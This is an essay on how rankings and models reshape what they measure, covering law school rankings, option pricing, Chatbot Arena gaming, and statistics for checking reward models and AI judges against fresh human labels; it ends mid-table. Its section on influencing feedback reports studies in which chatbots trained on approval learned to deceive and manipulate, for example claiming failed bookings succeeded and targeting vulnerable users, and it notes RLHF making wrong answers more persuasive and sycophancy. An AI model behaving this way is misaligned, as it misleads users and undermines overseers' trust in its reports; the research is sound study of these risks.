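Espeland and Sauder found several ways rankings could become self-fulfilling. Strong applicants preferred the higher-ranked of two schools, even when the gap was due to chance, and their grades and test scores then improved that school's selectivity figures. University administrators considered rank when they set budgets, so a school that rose could get more money for the things the formula rewarded. Schools also changed to fit the formula. A school that had chosen to serve working adults or local students with modest test scores lost points for doing so, which gave it a reason to become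 more like other schools.

The reputation surveys created an especially direct feedback loop. They asked respondents to rate nearly 200 schools, most of them unfamiliar. An easy way to rate an unfamiliar school is to recall its rank from last year. Respondents who do this turn last year's rank into this year's reputation score, which is the largest part of the new rank.

Suppose two equally good schools differ by 2 points one year because a few more of one school's graduates happened to find jobs in time. If survey respondents copied the last ranking, reputation's 40 percent weight would preserve a lead of 0.8 points the next year and 0.32 the year after. If selectivity also followed rank that closely, 65 percent of the lead would remain each year, leaving 1.3 points and then about 0.85. Real respondents and applicants don't copy the ranking exactly, but the example shows that a lucky lead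 tends to fade, and fades more slowly the more people act on the ranking.

### What the schools did to raise their numbers

The ranking changed how schools spent money. Espeland and Sauder describe schools that gave more scholarship money to applicants with high test scores, which left less for students who needed it. Schools also mailed expensive brochures about their professors to people who might fill in the reputation survey.

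The rankings also changed people's jobs. Admissions officers put more weight on test scores, and careers staff spent more time tracking down graduates to ask whether they had found work. Nearly every administrator in the study said the demands for data had grown. Deans had to explain each fall in rank to students, alumni and the university, even if nothing at the school had changed.

Some schools manipulated the figures. Espeland calls the usual method *reverse engineering*, in which a school breaks its rank into components, decides which ones it can control, and works backwards from the number it wants. For example, the grades and test scores of transfer students didn't count, so a school could admit fewer students in the first year and fill the remaining places with transfers in the second. Schools encouraged applications from people they were going to reject. They counted any job as a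 placement, hired their own unemployed graduates until the reporting date had passed, and paid law firms to hire them.

The magazine gradually revealed more about its methods because educators demanded it, which made some of this easier. It later stopped publishing all the weights within the placement score to make gaming harder, but that also made the score harder for schools and applicants to understand.

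Interviews can't show how many of these changes would have happened anyway, and administrators who disliked the ranking had a motive to blame it. Some of the effects may have been good, since a school that hires more careers staff probably helps its graduates. But the gaming, such as paying a law firm to employ a graduate until a particular date, is hard to explain without the ranking.

Schools also found it hard to leave the rankings. In November 2022, Yale and Harvard announced that they would stop supplying data, and many other law schools followed. The magazine kept ranking them from public information, though it changed the formula and gave the reputation surveys less weight.

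### A private score reaches users only through the product

A reward model resembles the law school ranking in that both put different qualities on a single scale, and both can turn a small gap in score into a large difference in outcome. Law schools reverse engineered the ranking formula to learn what would raise their rank. Training does something similar to the reward model through trial and error, so nobody has to decide to game the score.

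Reward models differ from law school rankings mainly in that their scores are not public. A law school's rank affects applicants because they read it, but chatbot users never see the score a reward model gives an answer, and other companies can't use that score to decide whom to hire or fund. The score affects users only by changing which answers they get, and those answers may then change what they expect or like. A reward model that no company uses in training therefore has no effect on users, whereas a law school could rise or fall because its rank was published.

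Employees do see the score, so they can react much as the deans did. The product manager whose goal is to raise "quality" to 78 might choose test questions that the new chatbot handles well, or work only on the components that improve fastest. Espeland expects more manipulation when a measure is public, when large rewards depend on it, and when the real goal is difficult or far removed from the number. She expects less when people think the measure is legitimate and have enough time to make real improvements.

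An AI team probably trusts a metric it designed more than the deans trusted a magazine, so it should be less likely to manipulate the metric cynically. But a team that believes in its score may pursue it just as hard and be less suspicious of the result.

### The formula that traders used to find bargains

Financial models offer a better-documented case of people acting on predictions. MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, uses *performativity* for the power of economic models to change the markets they describe. The book separates several claims that people often confuse:

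- *Generic performativity*: people in the market use the model.
- *Effective performativity*: using it makes a difference to what happens.
- *Barnesian performativity*, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes: using it makes the market more like the model.
- *Counterperformativity*: using it makes the market less like the model.

A company that buys simulated customers and ignores their answers shows only generic performativity, meaning that the model is used. Evidence that many firms use a model therefore doesn't show whether it has changed anyone.

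MacKenzie's main example is the option-pricing formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973 and Robert C. Merton helped to develop. A call option is the right to buy a share at a set price up to a set date. The formula calculates a fair price for that right from the share's current price, the price and date in the contract, a risk-free interest rate and the share's *volatility*, or how much its price fluctuates.

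Volatility is the only input that is hard to observe, so traders can run the formula backwards, entering the option's market price to find the volatility that would justify it. Two options on the same share with the same expiry date should give the same volatility.

Option prices didn't fit the Black-Scholes formula well at first. When the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on April 26, 1973, call options traded at 30 to 40 percent above the formula's prices. MacKenzie and Bamford report in *Counterperformativity* that one of the first traders to use the model phoned Scholes in a panic and called it a joke. Scholes and Merton checked their work and told him the model was right. The trader then asked his firm for more money to sell overpriced options.

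Black began selling sheets of theoretical prices, and traders used them to find options that were expensive or cheap relative to others. Suppose one option on a share implied a volatility of 30 percent and another implied 24. A trader would sell the first and buy the second. As more traders did this, they pushed the two prices toward the same implied volatility, about 27 percent. MacKenzie writes in *An Equation and Its Worlds* (2003) that by the second half of the 1970s the gaps between Chicago's prices and the model's had become too small to matter economically.

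The standard test of the model checked whether options on the same share implied the same volatility. Traders had been making money from trades that removed differences in implied volatility, and those trades helped the model pass the test.

The model also helped make one of its own assumptions true. It assumed that traders could borrow the full cost of their shares, which American rules prohibited in 1973. Regulators later let professional options traders do so if their holdings stayed close to the amounts calculated with the model. Not all of the improvement was due to the model, since trading also became cheaper for other reasons. MacKenzie doesn't claim that anyone can separate the causes precisely.

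### When using a model makes it less accurate

Option prices had been moving towards the model's for over a decade when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent on October 19, 1987. Afterwards, options on the same asset no longer implied a single volatility. Protection against a large fall cost more than the model's price, and this pattern, known as the *volatility skew*, has lasted.

The model may have contributed to the crash. Large investors had bought *portfolio insurance*, which used option theory to limit their losses by selling as prices fell. The theory assumes a trader can sell without affecting the price. This is roughly true for one small investor, but if many large ones follow the same rule, their sales push prices down and trigger more sales. That would be counterperformativity, because using the model would have produced the kind of price movement that is nearly impossible under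 the model. However, MacKenzie concludes that nobody can determine how much portfolio insurance worsened the crash.

MacKenzie and Bamford add two other ways that using a model can make it less accurate. People can game a model that regulators or other gatekeepers rely on, as they argue happened before the banking crisis of 2007–08. People can also use a model to prevent what it describes. Their example is a family of models, advocated by the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, in which extreme price movements are fairly common. People adopted these models to make such movements less likely.

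Overoptimization is similar to the gaming case, since training on a reward model's scores makes those scores less accurate. Deliberate counterperformativity also has a plausible use in AI. If a company predicts which users will become too dependent on its chatbot and helps them avoid it, many of its predictions will turn out to be false, and the model will look like a failure if it is judged only by its accuracy.

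### Did the formula succeed because it was right?

The sociologist Healy objects that performativity leaves out the most obvious reason the formula succeeded, which is that it worked. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake that doubled every price, traders could have used the formula in the same way, but they would have lost money and stopped. MacKenzie uses the same example and agrees that an arbitrary formula would not have lasted. Healy complains that this point then plays too little part in the explanation.

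Healy also thinks the weaker kinds of performativity are too easy to satisfy. Markets consist of things people do, so it isn't surprising that ideas about markets affect them. But he doesn't think the formula simply gave the correct price all along, since its fit later got worse. He compares the formula to a trick that always wins a game. The trick is a real discovery, but once everyone knows it, nobody can go on playing the old game.

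Competition corrects preference models less reliably than it corrected options formulas. A trader who relied on a bad formula lost money to someone with a better one, often quickly, but no trader profits from correcting a reward model that misjudges users. Competing products may eventually attract those users, but people can stay with a chatbot for its price, its features or out of habit. A preference model could therefore influence people for a long time without accurately describing what they want.

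*On Performativity* (2017) goes further than Healy and argues that the options model never became self-fulfilling, and that the crash proved the financial world had never fitted the theory. The two positions can be reconciled, because option prices could match the formula's prices for years even though shares remained more likely to crash than the formula assumed. Similarly, users' ratings could match a reward model's predictions without showing that the answers were good for them.

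Another criticism is of the word "performative", which the philosopher J. L. Austin used for statements such as "I apologize", where saying the words is the act. Mäki's *Performativity* (2013) points out that publishing a formula doesn't itself set prices. People have to learn the formula, believe it and trade on it, and each step is an ordinary cause that might not have happened. MacKenzie and Bamford accept that they are describing causes. Similarly, someone who claims that a reward model changed users has to show that training changed the answers and that the answers then changed the users.

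*Performativity of Theory, Arbitrary Conventions, and Possible Worlds* argues, against some management researchers, that human nature limits how far any theory can remake people. That seems right, so it may be better to ask how strongly people respond to a model than whether they respond at all.

### A model that doubles a preference and then predicts it perfectly

*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt, treats this question mathematically. In the paper, new data depend on which model the developer released, whereas ordinary machine learning assumes that new data will come from the same source as the data used to fit the model.

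Let L(m, n) be the average error of model m when it predicts people who have been living with model n. A model m is *stable* if L(m, m) is no larger than L(k, m) for any model k, so retraining m on the people it has affected would not change it. A model m is *optimal* if L(m, m) is no larger than L(k, k) for any k, so it has the lowest error when each model is tested on people who had lived with it.

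Suppose the company's chatbot became long-winded because users got used to long answers. People who have never used it want answers of one paragraph on average. Once they use it, they want an average of one paragraph plus half the length of the current version's answers. The company surveys its users, fits a model to their responses, and sets the next version's answers to the length the model predicts.

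| Version | Paragraphs offered | Paragraphs users then want | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 0.125 |
| After many versions | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The model's error halves with each version, so the company's records show steady improvement. The model eventually predicts users' preference perfectly, but by then it has doubled that preference. The company never ignores its users, and every survey records their wishes correctly.

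The final value depends on how strongly people respond. If they add a fraction k of the last offer to their original wish of 1, repeated retraining brings the preferred length towards 1/(1 − k), which is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, preferred length keeps growing without limit. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions on how the model measures error, repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if people respond weakly enough.

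In this example, 2 paragraphs is both stable and optimal, but the stable and optimal lengths can differ if the product also affects how much people disagree. Suppose users disagree more when answers are longer, and the variance of their preferred lengths is a quarter of the square of the length offered. At 2 paragraphs, the model has the average right, but the variance is 1, so its average squared error is also 1. At 1 paragraph, users want 1.5 on average. The squared error in the average is 0.25 and the variance is 0.25, so the average squared error is 0.5. Offering 1 paragraph is therefore optimal, but the company wouldn't stay there, because its next survey would show that users wanted 1.5.

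"Optimal" here means only that predictions have the lowest error, not that users are better off. If longer answers made people's tastes more alike, the optimal model would offer more than 2 paragraphs, because people who all want the same thing are easier to predict.

Nobody knows the value of k for a real chatbot, and it probably differs for length, tone and political opinion. A changed preference isn't necessarily worse, since someone who learns to appreciate a detailed explanation may be glad of it. But the accuracy figures are the same whether users have learned something or merely got used to padding.

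### Chatbots built for a public vote

Chatbot Arena, an influential measure in AI, is as public as the law school ranking. Anyone can visit the website, type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to fit reward models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that some models may have overfitted to the format and subjects that are popular on the site.

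In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417, near the top of the ranking. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that score, not the version people could download. LMArena, which runs the ranking, published a sample of the experimental version's conversations, and many of the answers were long, chatty and full of emoji. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it updated its own rules. The version Meta had released later ranked about 32nd.

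*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 2 million Arena comparisons and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta had 27 private versions on the main ranking in the month before Llama 4's release. Singh and colleagues don't know what those versions scored, so they tested the advantage by entering two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

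Gaps of this size would represent only a small difference in quality. A 17-point lead means winning about 52 percent of comparisons, and a 38-point lead means winning about 55 percent. But the expected top score rises with the number of versions entered. The copies' scores had margins of error of roughly 20 points either way. If a company entered 27 identical copies with that margin, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. Real versions also differ in quality, so choosing the best of them would bring a larger gain. The size of that gain is unclear, because the study's simulations put it at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

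A company can also make its model better at the Arena specifically. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different proportions of Arena data and compared them with one of Meta's older models.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on Arena-style questions | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

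The win rate more than doubled, while scores on the general knowledge test didn't improve. An AI judge graded the Arena-style answers, so the win rate shows what the judge preferred rather than how people would have voted. The knowledge test is multiple-choice, so it wouldn't measure a real improvement in conversation. Still, one would expect this pattern if training fitted the models to the Arena's questions and style.

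The Arena lacks one of the law schools' feedback loops because voters don't know which model wrote an answer and so can't favor a famous name. But a well-funded developer's lead may still help to sustain itself through data. According to the study, Google and OpenAI each received roughly a fifth of all the data from the site, partly because the site showed their models more often. About 7 percent of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month, so a company with more of one month's questions can prepare better for the next month's.

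Most of the study's core team worked at Cohere, which competes in the ranking and began the investigation after its model seemed to be shown too rarely. LMArena disputed the findings and said that every developer was free to submit more models. In 2024, before either controversy, it had introduced a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena publish all scores permanently and limit private versions, for example to three per company at a time.

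The Arena remained influential after the controversies. In January 2026, LMArena raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. By then it was also selling evaluations to AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks are its customers.

In the Arena, the products changed to suit the voters. There is no good evidence that the voters' tastes also changed, though people who use chatbots every day may come to see the chatbots' style as normal.

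### When a chatbot can influence its own feedback

A system trained on users' reactions can raise its score by giving them what they want or by changing how they react, and the training signal doesn't distinguish between the two. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2022) studied this with simulated users whose tastes depended on what they had already seen. Recommenders trained to keep these users engaged over a long period learned to shift the users' tastes. A penalty could reduce the shifts, but the researchers first had to define which shifts were acceptable.

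*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) compares eight ways of deciding what a system should aim for when its user's preferences can change. Two options are to serve the preferences the user has now or those the user will have afterwards. A system that serves the later preferences may benefit from creating ones that are easy to satisfy, while one that serves only the original preferences may resist changes the person would welcome, such as learning to enjoy a new subject. All eight approaches either allow influence that seems undesirable or are too cautious to be much use.

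In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained fairly small chatbots on approval from simulated users who were doing things like booking a trip or asking for personal advice. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate or deceive. When a booking failed, for example, a chatbot could earn approval by saying the booking had succeeded.

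In one version of the experiment, only 2 percent of users responded well to manipulation. The chatbots learned to recognize those users and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. A company would have trouble noticing this, because a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 percent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Adding safety training or using an AI judge to filter the training data sometimes helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

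The users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers had made some of them easy to manipulate. The results show that a model can learn to pick out such people if they are among its users and their approval counts as reward. They don't show how often this happens in commercial products, where companies mix user feedback with other signals. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best-known case of user feedback contributing to flattery, but nobody has shown that the model picked out vulnerable users.

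Experiments with people support parts of the argument. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers, both before and after the model was trained on human preferences. The training did not make the answers more accurate, but the rate at which people accepted wrong ones rose by 24.1 percent on questions about long texts and 18.3 percent on programming tasks. People's approval went up because the model's answers had become more persuasive, and a preference model fitted to their verdicts would have recorded an improvement.

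*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, reports two experiments on how flattery affects the people who receive it. Some of the 1,604 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again, so training a chatbot on such ratings would reward answers that change people's views in this way. The experiments measured reactions soon after the conversation, so they don't show whether the changes last.

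### Why rising agreement is ambiguous

Suppose the chatbot company's preference model now agrees with users 75 percent of the time, up from 60 percent last year. The engineers may have improved the model. The chatbot may also have started producing answers that are easier to judge, or users may have got used to its style.

A preference model's agreement with users can rise even when nobody changes their mind. If 60 of 100 users prefer short answers and the model always predicts that a user will prefer the short one, it is right about 60 percent of them. If the company then makes every answer short and half of the 40 users who wanted longer ones leave, the model is right about 60 of the remaining 80, or 75 percent.

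Asking current users again won't distinguish between these explanations, however carefully the company does it. In the example of the growing answers, a new survey of users would find that they want 2 paragraphs, as the model predicts, but people who had never used the chatbot would still ask for 1.

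## Checking the model against fresh human judgments

Even if a chatbot has changed what its users want, a new survey can show whether the preference model still matches what they want now. The company needs a *validation sample*, a set of fresh human judgments used to check the model, not to build it. A few hundred judgments can be enough, because statisticians can combine a small number of human answers with a very large number of predicted ones.

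The evidence on these methods comes mainly from statistical theory and published datasets of human labels. OpenAI has also published forecasts of how often its own models would misbehave and compared them with what happened.

### Correcting 100,000 simulated answers with 400 real ones

Suppose the chatbot company has a simulator fill in a satisfaction survey on behalf of 100,000 customers, based on each one's conversation with the chatbot. The simulator marks 72 percent of them as satisfied. If the company treated these answers as the customers' own, the margin of error would be only 0.3 percentage points, because the sample is so large.

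The company also picks 400 of the customers at random and asks them directly. Of these, 61 percent say they are satisfied, while the simulator had marked 70 percent of the same 400 as satisfied. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to use the difference:

corrected estimate = model's average over all cases + average of (human − model) over the checked cases.

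Here that is 72 + (61 − 70) = 63 percent. The 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the differences / 400 + variance of the predictions / 100,000).

Suppose the simulator and the customer disagreed in 68 of the 400 cases, or 17 percent. In 52 of them the simulator marked a dissatisfied customer as satisfied, and in 16 it made the opposite mistake. The variance of the differences is 0.17 − 0.09², or about 0.162, and the margin comes to 4.0 points. The 400 real answers alone would have given 61 percent, plus or minus 4.8 points. To reach a margin of 4.0 without the simulator, the company would have had to ask about 585 customers, so the 100,000 simulated answers improve precision as much as asking about 185 more customers would.

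Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of real answers. A million simulated answers would reduce the margin by less than a hundredth of a point, whereas asking another 400 customers would reduce it to 2.8 points. A simulator that disagreed with customers in 30 percent of cases would widen the margin to 5.3 points, and the company would do better to ignore it.

The method extends one that survey statisticians have long used, and it works with any model, however biased. But the people must come from the same population as the simulated cases, although the paper also covers some situations where they don't. If the company had to invite 4,000 customers to get 400 replies, those who replied may be unusually happy or angry, and the formula won't correct for that. The simulator also must not have been trained on those 400 answers, or it will look more accurate than it is.

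The correction applies only to the average, so the company still doesn't know which of the other customers the simulator got wrong. A customer who enjoyed a flattering but useless answer also counts as satisfied in both the simulated and the human ratings.

### How many people a simulator is worth

A company often uses a simulator because nobody has yet asked real people the question. It may still have real people's answers to similar questions. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) presents a method for using those answers to decide how much to trust the simulated answers to a new question.

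Suppose the company has 200 old survey questions that real customers answered. It has the simulator answer them too, and for each question it calculates a confidence interval from the first few simulated answers. Then it counts how many of the 200 intervals exclude the real customers' average. It repeats this with more simulated answers per question. The intervals narrow around the simulator's average, so more of them exclude the real customers' average.

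The company stops at the largest number of simulated answers that keeps the misses acceptably rare. For a 95 percent interval, the limit is 2.5 percent of the questions, or five out of 200. This is half the usual 5 percent because the customers' averages are also estimates, and comparing intervals with them can overlook about half of the true misses. The company then uses only that many simulated answers for the new question, even if it could generate a million.

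In the satisfaction survey, collecting more simulated answers can make the company more certain of a wrong number. If the simulator's average is 72 percent and the truth is 63, an ordinary 95 percent interval around 72 excludes 63 once it is based on more than about 96 answers.

Huang and colleagues interpret the chosen number as the number of people the model is worth, meaning that its answers are as informative as answers from that many people. They tested the method on opinion surveys and school test questions, and the number varied considerably between models and between the two subjects. Their guarantee holds on average over questions that resemble the old ones, so a simulator that did well on 200 questions about delivery times could do much worse on a question about privacy.

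The 185 extra people in the satisfaction survey are what the simulator adds when 400 customers have already answered the same question. Huang and colleagues instead estimate how many people a simulator is worth when nobody has answered. The digital twins in the mega-study were worth about ten people in roughly this sense.

### Testing whether an AI judge can replace a rater

An AI judge's agreement with raters is hard to interpret without knowing how well the raters agree with one another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure that accounts for this and gives a yes-or-no result.

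At least three people and the judge label the same items, usually 50 to 100. The procedure then leaves out each person in turn and compares how well that person and the judge match the remaining people. Suppose three experts label 100 pairs of answers. The expert who was left out matches the other two better than the judge does on 20 pairs, the judge matches them better on 15, and the remaining 65 are ties, so the expert is ahead by 5 percentage points.

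The judge can still win this comparison, because Calderon and colleagues give it an allowance for being cheaper. They suggest 20 points against experts, 15 against skilled raters such as trained students, and 10 against crowd workers. The judge wins if a statistical test shows that the human's lead is smaller than the allowance. With 100 pairs, a lead of 5 points is clearly smaller than 20 but not clearly smaller than 10, so the judge would beat the expert with a 20-point allowance but not with a 10-point one. It passes overall if it beats at least half of the people, after a correction for running several tests at once.

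The researchers tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some prompt wording. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts compared chatbots' conversations. Of the ten datasets, it is the closest to what AI companies use judges for. Results also differed within a single task. On pictures of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about color but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

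With an allowance above 30 points, nearly every model passed on every dataset, and with one below 5 points, nearly every model failed. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that a researcher can justify, including by how harmful mistakes would be. Their suggested values are most lenient where the humans are experts, because experts are expensive, but a hospital might reasonably want the strictest values there.

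A newer version removes the requirement that the same people label every item, which large rating projects seldom meet. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) randomly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and measures how much agreement among the three changes. By default, the test allows disagreement to rise by a tenth. For example, if agreement among people is 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it can fall to 0.34 with the judge included.

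The test covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. The number rose to 95 when each model used whichever prompt worked best, though choosing the best of several prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most successful model, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. One dataset of photographs had correct answers, so accuracy could be measured. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

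### What a pass does not permit

Both tests compare the judge with one person, but a judge that matches one rater may not match the majority vote of three. Passing therefore supports using the judge as one more rater, but a company that wants to replace a whole panel needs stronger evidence.

A judge can also pass without being good at the task. In a dataset of news summaries, people gave the top mark for factual consistency 89 percent of the time. Mistral, one of the weaker models, also gave mostly top marks and passed easily on this quality, although its scores across the whole dataset correlated at only 0.12 with people's. Stronger models gave the top mark about 30 percent of the time and did worse. Mistral would be little use for finding the rare summary that contains an invented claim, which is presumably the reason to check consistency. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight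 to rare labels in such cases.

When people hardly agree with one another, even a judge that answers at random may pass the test. Omar and colleagues found that this can happen when human agreement is below 0.1, and they recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets in which people compared AI-generated outputs fell below that level, so the test is least informative for the kind of label that goes into a reward model. A careless or dishonest company could also get its judge to pass by hiring poor raters, so anyone who reports a pass should also report the raters' agreement.

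A judge can pass when all raters are pooled and still not represent every group of raters. One dataset contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations by people from 13 overlapping groups, defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled the raters. When they tested each group separately, three of the four failed among Latinx raters, and only Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model, passed in every group.

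Finally, a passing result applies only to the kind of material tested. Calderon and colleagues advise testing each domain separately. Training a chatbot against the judge also changes the chatbot's outputs, so the original 100 items may no longer resemble what the judge has to grade.

### A forecast that OpenAI could check

In a method it calls *Deployment Simulation*, OpenAI replays recent conversations with a candidate model to produce forecasts that it can later compare with real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a technical paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the results in detail.

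For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered forecasts for 20 kinds of unwanted behavior, from hateful content to lying about tool use, along with the rules for scoring them. They filed the first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed revised forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team made all the final forecasts without seeing the results, but made some of them after the launch.

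Across GPT-5.4 and earlier releases, the simulation's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, the forecast would be about 7 or 15. When a behavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent). OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past, got 7 of the 13 right. Only four of the 13 cases involved GPT-5.4, and the researchers made the other nine forecasts retrospectively for older models. When behaviors that the usual tests don't cover are included, the simulation got the direction right for about 84 percent of large changes.

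| Behavior (per 100,000 replies) | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Overall, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's behavior about as well as assuming it would behave like its predecessor. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better on the 11 behaviors that changed a lot, where it was closer for eight. Its forecast that lying about tools would triple was impressive, and someone deciding on a release would want to know it.

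The largest forecasting error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. This behavior was 21 times as common as forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the real product, which engineers can reduce. They also disclose that one figure they had registered was wrong in their method's favor. Registration makes such mistakes easier to find, and a company that announced only its successes would have had no reason to disclose this one.

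OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, so the company still needs tests designed to provoke rare but disastrous behavior. The simulation covers only the next reply, not how a user would respond to it. The study also left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, where people may well behave differently.

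GPT-5 graders produced both the actual rates in the table and the forecasts, so people would still have to check the labels. A random sample of 400 replies is too small, since it would probably contain no cases of emotional reliance. It would be better to read every reply the grader flags and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the grader flags 32 of 100,000 replies, and people confirm 24 of them. They also read 1,000 unflagged replies and find one that the grader should have caught. This suggests that the grader missed about 100 cases in the full set, which would put the true number near 124. Even if they found none, the grader could still have missed as many as 300. Checking a grader for rare behavior therefore requires reading many replies, most of them unflagged.

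Outsiders can run a rougher version with public data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates of how often misaligned behaviors occur were, on average, within a factor of about three of OpenAI's real rates. The errors were far larger for behaviors linked to agents, which hardly existed at the time of those conversations. A model did the grading here too, and the researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI model may grade other OpenAI models more favorably when it compares different companies' chatbots.

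### How often to ask again

AI companies used to be more open about their schedules for collecting human comparisons. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2, an open chatbot model, reports that the company collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches. Raters compared answers from recent versions of the chatbot, because a reward model fitted to old answers becomes less accurate as the chatbot changes.

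Accounts of current models rarely give a schedule for checking them against fresh human judgments. Anthropic, for example, still uses crowd workers' choices but hasn't published how often it refits its models on them. The clearest published routine is still Bing's weekly relabeling of search results.

A company that collects new judgments only before a release may wait too long. Williams and colleagues found that rates of unwanted behavior often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes to the system prompt, which companies can make without announcing a new model. People also start using a chatbot for different things when a school term begins or a new feature appears. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period but later concluded that the most recent ones would probably have given better forecasts.

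Cost is a poor reason to skip the check when ordinary raters can do the labeling. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items often suffice. With three labels per item, at the 2023 estimate of $0.67 per human label, one check costs about $200. The chatbot company could run it every week for less than its AI judge costs in three weeks. If the check instead requires an attorney who charges $400 an hour and needs five minutes per label, it costs $10,000, and a company might reasonably run it only a few times a year.

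The team wants to refit its preference model on the new labels, but labels used for refitting no longer provide an independent check. The same problem arises, less obviously, if the team rewrites an AI judge's prompt until the judge matches the 400 answers in the validation sample. The simplest solution is to split each new batch at random, using one part for refitting and the other for checking. The team should also retire the old validation sample after a few rounds of adjustments. Public datasets carry a similar risk, and Calderon and colleagues warn that some of theirs may have been in the models' training data, in which case a judge could be reproducing memorized labels instead of predicting them.

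### Finding small groups and new uses

In the satisfaction survey, the simulator overestimated satisfaction by 9 points on average. Suppose 5 percent of customers write in a second language, and the simulator overestimates their satisfaction by 28 points and everyone else's by 8. The average is still 9 (0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 28). A random sample of 400 would include only about 20 of these customers. If the simulator is wrong for 36 percent of them, the margin of error on their gap is 23 points, so the team might easily dismiss the gap as noise.

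The company can instead choose 100 customers from the small group and 300 from the rest, then weight the results so that the small group again counts for 5 percent. The margin for the small group falls to about 10 points, while the overall margin rises only from 4.0 to about 4.3. This is a good trade, but someone has to decide in advance which groups matter, and the company has to know who belongs to them. It can easily detect a customer's language but usually not their age or ethnicity, and asking about those creates other problems. For subjective questions, the raters' backgrounds matter too. The three models that failed among Latinx raters would have passed if nobody had recorded those backgrounds.

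New uses are harder to plan for because a team can't set a quota for a use it hasn't thought of. It can group recent conversations by topic and take extra cases from groups that are growing quickly or weren't in the last sample. It can also add cases where two preference models disagree. But it should always choose part of the sample purely at random. Cases where the models disagree won't reveal the errors they share, and a sample of only suspected problems can't show how common those problems are unless the team knows how likely it was to pick each case.

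A sample of a company's traffic, however it is drawn, leaves out people who gave up on the product. If most of the customers who write in a second language left last year, those who stayed are probably the ones the chatbot serves best. The company would have to contact former customers to find out, and few of them will want to fill in a survey.

### When the human labels come from a model

All these methods assume that people make the judgments themselves. Some OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do their work, which suggests that this isn't always true. A rater paid by the task also has an obvious reason to ask a chatbot for the answer.

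Suppose a quarter of the 400 customers in the satisfaction survey were actually paid raters who let a model answer for them, and the model always gave the same answer as the simulator. The reported satisfaction rate would rise from 61 to about 63 percent, and disagreement with the simulator would fall from 17 to about 13 percent.

| | All answers from people | A quarter copied from a model |
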